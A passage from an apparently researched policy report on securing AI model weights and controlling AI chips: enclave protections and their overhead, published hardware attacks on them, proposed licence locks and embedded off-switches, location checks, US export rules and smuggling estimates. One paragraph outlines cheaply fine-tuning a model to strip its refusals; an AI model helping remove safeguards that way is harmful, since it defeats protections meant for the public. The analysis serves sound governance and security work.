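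The key service is another weak point. It is most convenient to run it in the developer's own account with the cloud company, but an attacker who takes over an administrator's account there can change the rule about who receives the key without attacking the chip. For levels 4 and 5 of the five-level scale for protecting weights, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a stricter requirement from the research organisation RAND that the key originate inside an enclave and stay there.

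Attestation shows which software is running, but not necessarily which machine is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client check a genuine server and then divert the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected real products, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

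An enclave can also enforce the terms of a lease. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security, in which a borrower ran an owner's model on the borrower's own machines. The borrower could use the model but could not read its weights. The owner received reliable figures on how much computing the borrower did, and had an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. The demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors, but the institute said it was not necessarily ready for deployment, because of its speed and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. The off-switch applied only to the leased model, so the borrower could still run any other model on the same machine.

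### Slowdown and many-chip clusters

On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before its newest, the measured overhead of enclaves is mostly below older estimates of 20% to 100%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same eight-chip server with enclaves on and off. With enclaves on, answering requests was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software and 30–40% slower with some standard configurations. Training on eight chips was 10–13% slower, entirely because the chips had to encrypt the data they sent each other. If that held for a training run with $100 million of compute, enclaves would add roughly $11 million to $15 million to the cost.

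*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports worse results on a similar server. The AI chip did matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed, but the service as a whole handled 13–27% less work. Yin and Wang traced most of the loss to the link between the main processor and the AI chip. With the protection on, transfers that would normally overlap have to queue, and each takes a fixed time to set up. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one common workload. In Nvidia's own test, throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%. All three teams work for companies with an interest in the technology, but all three found that the protection slows communication far more than calculation. A developer should therefore measure its own workload before budgeting for an enclave.

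Large models need many chips working together. Blackwell servers support enclaves for groups of one, two, four or eight chips, with encrypted links between them. Ansari's statement in April 2026 that enclaves on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips is therefore out of date. But the cloud company runs the software that controls the switches between the chips, and Yin and Wang found that a customer cannot yet check that software by attestation.

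Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, extends the enclave to a full rack of 72 AI chips. Nvidia announced this in January 2026, with partner systems due in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

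Many models need only one rack to run, but a training run on 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 racks. Each rack could form an enclave and encrypt the data it sends to the others. Asad and Grunseid expect protected transfers between servers to be harder than transfers within one server, but they did not measure them. Enclaves are therefore much better established for protecting a finished model in use than for protecting a frontier model throughout its training.

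### Licences that expire

An enclave controls who receives a particular secret, but it does not stop the chip's owner from training a dangerous new model outside it. To prevent that, the chip needs a control that its owner cannot turn off.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would stop the chip from running unless the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid licence. Early versions could rely on occasional physical inspections to catch tampering, and later versions would be harder to tamper with.

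Basic enforcement may not need new chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence scheme that a manufacturer could add by firmware update, possibly within a year, to chips that already have certain fairly common security features. A RAND design, which Ansari summarises, would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed, so a 100-day training run would take about 27 years. Intel has used a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

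### The guarantee processor

A licence is a crude control because it lets a chip run any workload. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective design called flexHEG. In each sealed enclosure, a guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all data and instructions passing in or out.

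The guarantee processor could count the operations in a training run and sign a statement that the total stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact figure. It could also enforce rules, and the most useful rule for preventing misuse might let a model run only on approved chips and only with its safeguards in place. A developer could then send a model to a data centre it did not fully trust, and the operator could use the model but not copy its weights or remove its safeguards.

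If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs statements. The circuit could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor would also block the AI chip unless its owner installed firmware updates regularly, for example every three months. Updates would fix security holes, but they could also change the rules, so whoever signs them would have a lot of power.

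Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of enforcement inside the chip is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Ansari notes that one guarantee processor is easier to protect than parts scattered across a chip, but is a single point of failure. Nobody has published a figure for how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

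### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across the chip to avoid a single point of failure. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control an ordinary but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

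Each block has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the function it controls. Petrie chose this arrangement because the authority can cut off a chip just by not signing new licences, whereas nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

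The random number keeps an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block got two licences a day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a given new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

The lock still depends on cryptography. Petrie's main design checks licences with elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge. Petrie therefore suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and one that uses no cryptography. The non-cryptographic block stores 10,000 secret bits, which the authority also knows, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an attacker who had kept them all would know at most half the bits. Forging the next licence would then take about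 2²⁵ guesses, or roughly a year at one guess per second. This protection depends on keeping the bits secret and limiting how fast an attacker can guess, and it weakens each time the authority issues a licence.

### What exists in late 2026

| Mechanism | State of development | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on one to eight AI chips | On sale and in use | Available now |
| Enclave on a 72-chip rack | In production | Depends on deliveries of new racks |
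| Leased model with a meter and off-switch | Demonstrated in 2023 on ordinary processors | Needs adapting to AI chips |
| Licence by firmware update | Published design | Possibly a year on suitable chips |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Published design, no working prototype | About 5½ to 8 years |
| Thousands of embedded off-switches | Paper design | At least one new chip generation, then years to replace older chips |

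The estimate for the guarantee processor comes from earlier work that Ansari cites on controls built into chips. Under that estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanism, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started at the end of 2026, such controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would keep working without the controls in the meantime. The technical volume of the flexHEG proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), argued that the system should be deployable by 2027 to be most useful. There was no working prototype as of April 2026, so anything beyond a basic version looks unachievable by that date.

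IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype. It argues for public funding on the grounds that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and that markets tend to undersupply public safety. Chipmakers might still want such controls for commercial reasons, such as keeping their product lines separate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that some customers have bought Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips in bulk to train AI, in breach of the company's terms. Demand for secure models has also already funded the development of enclaves. But a company protecting its revenue only needs controls that deter ordinary customers, which is a much lower standard than stopping a state.

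### Attacks by people with physical access

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated server enclaves with cheap equipment. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server and under $1,000 of equipment. They used it to extract secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in some cases these included the keys that sign attestation reports, taken from fully updated machines. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two other physical attacks from around the same time that used equipment costing between $50 and $1,000.

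Another attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, an attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device that costs under $200. The researchers took full control of protected programs on one Intel system, but the effect on AMD's was more limited. Because the weakness is in the hardware, a simple software update can't fix it.

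The chip makers did not dispute the findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail, because its enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel and AMD gave the same reason in response to DDRop. Their position is reasonable for servers in a guarded building, but it does not help a developer who sends a model to a data centre whose operator might steal it. For models at the top two security levels, RAND asks for enclaves that resist physical attack, so a developer aiming for those levels has to supplement the processor's protections with guards, locked rooms and inspections.

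Locks on performance have failed too. In 2021 Nvidia sold a card for cryptocurrency mining with most of its memory and some of its processing units disabled. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that in 2026 an independent researcher who publishes as Kate tampered with such a card and raised its usable memory from 8 to 80 gigabytes. The altered card also had more active processing units than the expensive data-centre chip based on the same silicon. Nvidia designed that lock to separate two products, and a licence lock on a newer chip could be much stronger. But one person undid settings meant to be permanent, and the owner of a chip throttled to 1% of its speed would have a far stronger reason to try.

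### Why the number of chips matters

Breaking the licence or off-switch on one chip achieves very little, because training a powerful model takes large numbers of chips. Petrie therefore aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If a skilled technician needed two working days to unlock a chip by hand, unlocking 10,000 would take 80 technicians a year, and they would probably ruin some of the chips. Equipment at $200 per chip would come to $2 million, a minor expense for the main adversary Petrie considers, a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. Finding the technicians and hiding their work would be harder than paying for the equipment.

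Running a model on many chips makes a licence scheme hard to evade, but it also makes the weights easier to steal. Every enclave that runs the model receives the key, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so breaking into any one chip is enough. If each chip had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being broken into in a given year, a model running on 10,000 chips would have about a 10% chance of being stolen that year.

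Even a licensing scheme would not force attackers to break each chip separately if every chip contained the same secret. An attacker could spend a year and a fortune extracting it from one chip, then unlock the rest with little more time or money. Petrie's main design stores only a public key on the chip, which can't be used to forge licences. Where a block does need a secret, Petrie would give each block its own. The licensing authority's private key is still worth stealing, so he would also use different keys for different batches of chips.

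TEE.fail showed that a stolen key can compromise more than the chip it came from. Nvidia's enclaves work with an enclave on the main processor, and SecurityWeek reports that attestation keys taken from Intel and AMD processors can also be used to compromise Nvidia's protection. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a false report for a machine with no protection, and a key service that accepts the report will release the weights. The service can limit the damage if it ties each attestation key to one known machine and cancels the key at the first sign of a problem.

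A flaw shared by many chips can be just as damaging as a shared key. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a weakness in AMD's enclaves that a dishonest cloud company could exploit through software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and that AMD listed firmware updates for earlier chip generations as well as the one tested. Such an attack takes almost no effort to repeat on another machine. The flaw is easier to fix than a physical weakness, but the operator has to install the update, so whoever verifies an attestation should reject machines with outdated firmware.

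The same problem could undermine Petrie's thousands of blocks. If an attacker has to defeat all 10,000 blocks and each attempt independently has a 99.9% chance of success, the chance of unlocking the whole chip is about 1 in 22,000. But if all the blocks share a design mistake, a single attack that exploits it defeats them all. Petrie would therefore use several block types from independent designers, though designers who work from the same specification may still make the same mistake.

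### Who holds the switch

Whoever controls a chip's off-switch can use it against lawful owners as well as smugglers. If the United States held the only licensing key for chips used in foreign hospitals, banks and armies, it could threaten to stop signing licenses during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than any technical one, and expects many states to reject remote disabling by a single authority. The Chip Security Act, which American lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The listed mechanisms include location checks, which do not disable chips by themselves, but a foreign buyer may reasonably wonder whether a later update could add that ability.

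The usual reply is to divide the power. Petrie and colleagues would allow a group of states to set the rules jointly, and a threshold key could enforce that arrangement for licences. The threshold needs care, because a licence expires unless enough governments renew it. Suppose nine governments share the key:

- If all nine must sign, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing. Each government has its own off-switch.
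- If any five can sign, shutting down the chips takes five refusals.
- If any three can sign, it takes seven refusals, but three friendly governments can keep a rule-breaker's chips running.

Countries would want a low threshold if they feared being cut off and a high one if they feared misuse. Petrie and colleagues also discuss workloads that no later rule could forbid, which would let a buyer keep essential services running whatever the key-holders decided. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop a data centre. Longer licences would give a country more time to negotiate if it were cut off, but would also give a thief more time to use stolen chips.

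Even with joint control of the key, the state where the chips are made could pressure the manufacturer to add a hidden switch that no vote can override. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the full design and letting all parties monitor the supply chain. Petrie also proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design. If every chip in a batch had the hidden switch, inspectors would need only one chip to find it, but they would have to recognise a small alteration among tens of billions of transistors. States would also need to share control of firmware updates, since a government that could sign them alone could rewrite the agreed rules.

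Nobody has built such a system or worked out its details. Ansari lists the open questions, including how to choose the governments, how to manage their keys and what should happen when one does not respond.

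## Controlling who has the chips

Most controls inside chips are years from deployment, but governments already restrict who can get the chips. To do this, they have to decide who may buy chips, check where the chips go and who rents time on them, and act on violations. The United States has gone furthest, because its companies design most of the leading AI chips. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, mainly to hold back a military and economic rival. A scheme to keep chips from people planning cyberattacks or weapons would need the same steps, so the American record is evidence of how well they work.

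### Why chips can be controlled

Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the tools that print circuits onto silicon, and American rules restrict those tools as well as the finished chips. Chinese developers have found it hard to do without foreign chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. Ansari warns that this concentration of production is weakening and may not last until the more ambitious chip controls are ready.

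Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts. That requires a major grid connection and produces heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. But 750 chips would draw only about one megawatt, which is ordinary for a factory, and eight would draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Climate simulations and other heavy computing also draw a lot of power, so monitors could mistake them for AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often this would happen.

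### Deciding who may buy

In the United States, exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send chips above a set performance level to certain countries, or to a company headquartered in one of them. The headquarters test is meant to stop a Chinese company from buying through a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. After the government abandoned a broader set of rules in 2025, exporters were unsure whether the test still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

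A licensing rule can be strict and still allow many chips to be exported. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse applications to export chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers and require buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

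The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to sell. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that about 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

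Few of those chips appear to have reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that sellers had delivered none by May, that a Commerce official described shipments in July as very few, and that Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. But the American government had approved the sales, and most of the chips were kept out by commercial and political decisions rather than by the licensing system.

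The buyers also had a chance to influence the terms. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes a committee summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. According to the summary, Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed licence conditions, Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and Teter presented their position to US agencies. It is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the changes. The department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants, and that the final conditions protected national security. The plan for H200 sales also included a 25% fee for the US government, which gave it a financial reason to approve them.

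Location checks and sealed chips do not prevent a sale that the government allows. Physical control of chips is therefore only as strict as the licensing body's policy, which can change much faster than engineers can change a chip.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

An often-quoted estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024 comes from the CNAS study, which modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large quantities directly from chip or server makers, and forward part of the stock. CNAS chose plausible ranges for inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. The results ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median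 of 140,000.

A separate check of three Chinese online marketplaces gave a similar order of magnitude. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. It describes this data as patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers can exaggerate their stock or list the same chips twice.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and converts everything into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000, about a third of all the AI compute in China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

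The range is wide because undetected smuggling leaves few records. Epoch AI adds up the known allegations and gets about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Its median guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that such cases represent 25% of all smuggling. If every allegation were true, that share would imply a total of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while a share of 80% would imply about 350,000 and a share of 10% would imply 2.8 million. Epoch AI lowers the result because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then combines the lowered figure with a second estimate, based on the number of sellers inside China and how much each sells.

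The licences can be compared with these figures because an H200 has the same rated processing power as an H100. The chips BIS approved in about six months would have supplied roughly a third more compute than all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

### Timing a chip's answer

CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. The usual method, timing the chip's answer to a signal, has three steps:

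1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that only it holds, and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal must travel to the chip and back, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of delay. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 12 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,800 km. The nearest point of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A reply after 20 milliseconds means the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen and Guangzhou. The slower reply does not show that the chip is in China, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur on a poor connection could take just as long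 to respond.

Honest owners can fail the test for ordinary reasons. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight. A chip in Bangkok, about 1,400 km from Singapore, would need at least 14 milliseconds to respond over a straight fibre. The cut-off for ruling out mainland China is just under 15, so a normal detour or a slow router would push the response past it. The chip also takes time to sign, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the circle's radius. The checker cannot assume the slower speed of fibre, because a cheat might use a radio link, which is almost as fast as light in a vacuum. The practical answer is to put more servers close to the data centres.

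Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that an owner could route such signals through other computers or disable them. Rerouting does not help a smuggler pass this test, because the random number must still reach the chip and the signature must come back. A relay can make the chip seem farther away but never nearer.

A stolen key defeats location verification. TEE.fail showed that signing keys can be extracted from server processors. Someone who extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could load it onto a computer in Singapore, which would answer within a millisecond or two. The speed of light limits how far away that computer can be, but only cryptography connects it to a particular chip. Verification therefore needs both a sound signature scheme and a chip that keeps its key secret.

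Disabling the signal is a more serious problem. A chip cannot respond if it is in a warehouse or its owner has disconnected it from the internet. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, and repairs, storage and network faults keep 1% of them offline at any time. A thief who removes 300 chips can hide them among the 1,000 that are offline for ordinary reasons. CNAS would require owners, as a condition of importing chips, to prove periodically where the chips are. Failure to respond would then start an inquiry, and someone would have to go and find the missing chips.

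Hoefer also objects that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or a customer with ties to China, and faster signals and better keys cannot help distinguish the two.

### Counting chips on site

Inspectors can look for chips that do not respond, but an operator that knows the date of a visit can easily prepare for it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an operator can move incriminating equipment off the site before the auditors arrive. An operator that has sold chips needs to bring some in instead. Suppose a company should have 1,000 chips at each of two sites but has secretly sold 1,000 of these 2,000 chips. With a week's notice of each visit, it can truck the remaining 1,000 to whichever site the inspectors will visit next.

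Inspectors can prevent this by coming at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do in addition to their scheduled visits. They can also visit all of a company's sites on the same day, or have each chip sign a random number with its own key, so nobody can present the same chip twice or fill a rack with empty cases. These measures cost more than a scheduled visit, and a foreign data centre has to agree to let inspectors in without warning, usually as a condition of buying the chips.

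Even an inspection by the chips' supplier can reveal a large discrepancy. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia inspected the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. The shortfall of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, since some chips may have been in storage or in transit, but it gives investigators something specific to ask about.

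### Tracking rules in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the software as a free tool, introduced in 2025, that monitors chips' health and verifies their identity and location. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery.

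The requirement depends on Nvidia's willingness to act against its own customers. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. The announcement was still a change of position, because an industry group including Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Bloomberg reporter Eastland.

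A law may soon replace this voluntary arrangement. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Eastland's sources said that the text had changed little, but Congress had not yet released the final version or voted on it. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* describes a possible showdown with the president over the chip measures.

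The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department wide discretion. Rehman, who writes as a layman, notes that Commerce could satisfy it with any one of a software check, a hardware check or a "periodic" audit. "Periodic" could mean visits on a fixed timetable, which would have the weakness already described. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to introduce the basic requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 draft. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them. If the law took effect in December 2026, the basic checks might not apply until December 2027 and the stronger ones until December 2030, if Commerce chose to require them at all.

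The bill would also require companies to report signs of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm. It would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Without such a record, inspectors would have no full list to compare with the chips they find on site.

### Checking who rents

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. This appeared to be legal, since BIS had advised that providing computing capacity did not count as an export.

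BIS (2026) announced a rule in November 2026 to close this route, effective 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Data centres already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

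"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that share work. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

To apply the rule, a data centre has to know who its customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks, including whether a restricted company directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre cannot supply this information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. But these checks can only trace ownership that appears in documents, and smugglers already use shell companies to buy chips and could use them to rent chips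 too.

The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate this kind of service. If a court agreed that BIS needed those powers, it could strike down the rule unless Congress passed that bill or a similar one.

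Identity checks for cloud customers could do more than keep out Chinese companies. Ansari describes proposals modelled on banking, in which a cloud company would verify a large customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. The company could also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert when the total approached a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

A customer can avoid both kinds of limit by splitting the work among providers. Suppose a company rents 700 chips from each of four unrelated data centres. It has 2,800 chips in total, nearly four times the threshold in the American rule, but each operator sees a customer below the threshold. The four sites might legally count as linked if the company used them all to train a single model, but the operators would have to find out about the other contracts. Providers could compare customer lists through a regulator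 or a shared register, but that would reveal commercially sensitive information, and a provider in a country outside the scheme could decline to take part.

Providers can also try to tell what a customer is doing from power use, network traffic and how heavily the chips are used. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false when training runs are rare. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six alarms will be false. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. The signals are even less useful for detecting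 misuse, because a program that searches for security flaws in a hospital's network uses a chip in much the same way as one that fixes them.

An enclave protects the customer's privacy and the developer's weights, but it also prevents the cloud company from noticing when a customer is using a stolen or altered model.

### Acting on violations

When the authorities find a violation, they can prosecute, impose fines, or put a company on the Entity List, which bars exporters from supplying it without a licence, but they usually cannot get the chips back. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the local police have no reason to help. The authorities also cannot switch the chips off remotely, because AI chips do not yet have that feature.

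In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department had by April 2026 indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers through a front company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of the servers to China, although other passages suggest that most of them went there. In a smaller case involving the company Hao Global, a plea deal records 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China.

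The Megaspeed case shows how long action can take even when investigators have a suspect. Khaleej Times reports that US authorities began looking into the company in 2024. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises what happened next. Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, roughly two years after the investigation began and during a political scandal over Nvidia's links to the company. The department says it followed proper procedure. According to the committee's summary, Nvidia's lawyer testified that the Commerce official in charge of export controls gave him permission to speak to the investigators. The investigators replied that sharing information about an open case would be "highly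 unusual".

Smugglers have a strong financial motive. Epoch AI puts the resale price of restricted servers at up to twice the maker's price, so $100 million of servers could bring in an extra $100 million. If a smuggler has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $400 million before the expected loss outweighs the gain. CNAS thinks that several documented cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million. Fines at that level would still leave smuggling profitable on average, though the prospect of prison might deter smugglers.

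Raising the chance of detection may be cheaper than raising the fines, since the enforcers have had so little money. CNAS estimates that three reported smuggling cases produced about $140 million in profit, while BIS spends $55 million a year on enforcing export controls. CNAS recommends a larger budget and rewards for informants, modelled on a programme at the US financial regulator that has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Informants suit this problem because a large smuggling operation needs drivers, accountants and technicians, any of whom might report it.

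### How little compute misuse needs

Even perfect control of large groups of chips would not affect most misusers, because using or adjusting an existing model takes far less compute than training one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The remote-access rule allows at most 750 H100s without a licence. If each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would need nearly eight months to train the model.

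Fine-tuning a copy of the finished model on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth as many. One server with eight H100s could do it in about half an hour and then run the altered model indefinitely. Regulators could not detect a single server through export rules or power monitoring, and a cloud customer could rent one for an afternoon. Chip controls therefore do little to stop a small group that has the weights, whether it stole them or downloaded an open-weight model. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

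Chip controls limit the scale of misuse. If one eight-chip server can run 50 copies of a model as hacking agents, an attack with 10,000 agents needs 200 servers, or 1,600 chips. A cloud company that checks its large customers has a fair chance of noticing such an order. Writing a single piece of malicious software or planning one laboratory procedure takes far fewer chips.

The case for controlling chips is strongest when the danger comes from someone training a powerful new model, but even there control is becoming less effective. Training has traditionally needed thousands of chips in one building with very fast connections. Distributed training spreads a run over several sites that exchange updates less often, so each site can be smaller and draw less power. Using the figures above, four sites with 700 chips each could complete the eight-month run in about two months if the connections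 between them caused no delay. In practice they would cause some delay, making the run slower than it would be with the same chips at one site.

Better training methods have a similar effect. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,250 in three years. A regulator could lower its threshold to keep pace, but each cut would bring more universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses under the rules and give inspectors many more sites to visit.

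## Trusting developers and governments to hold the models

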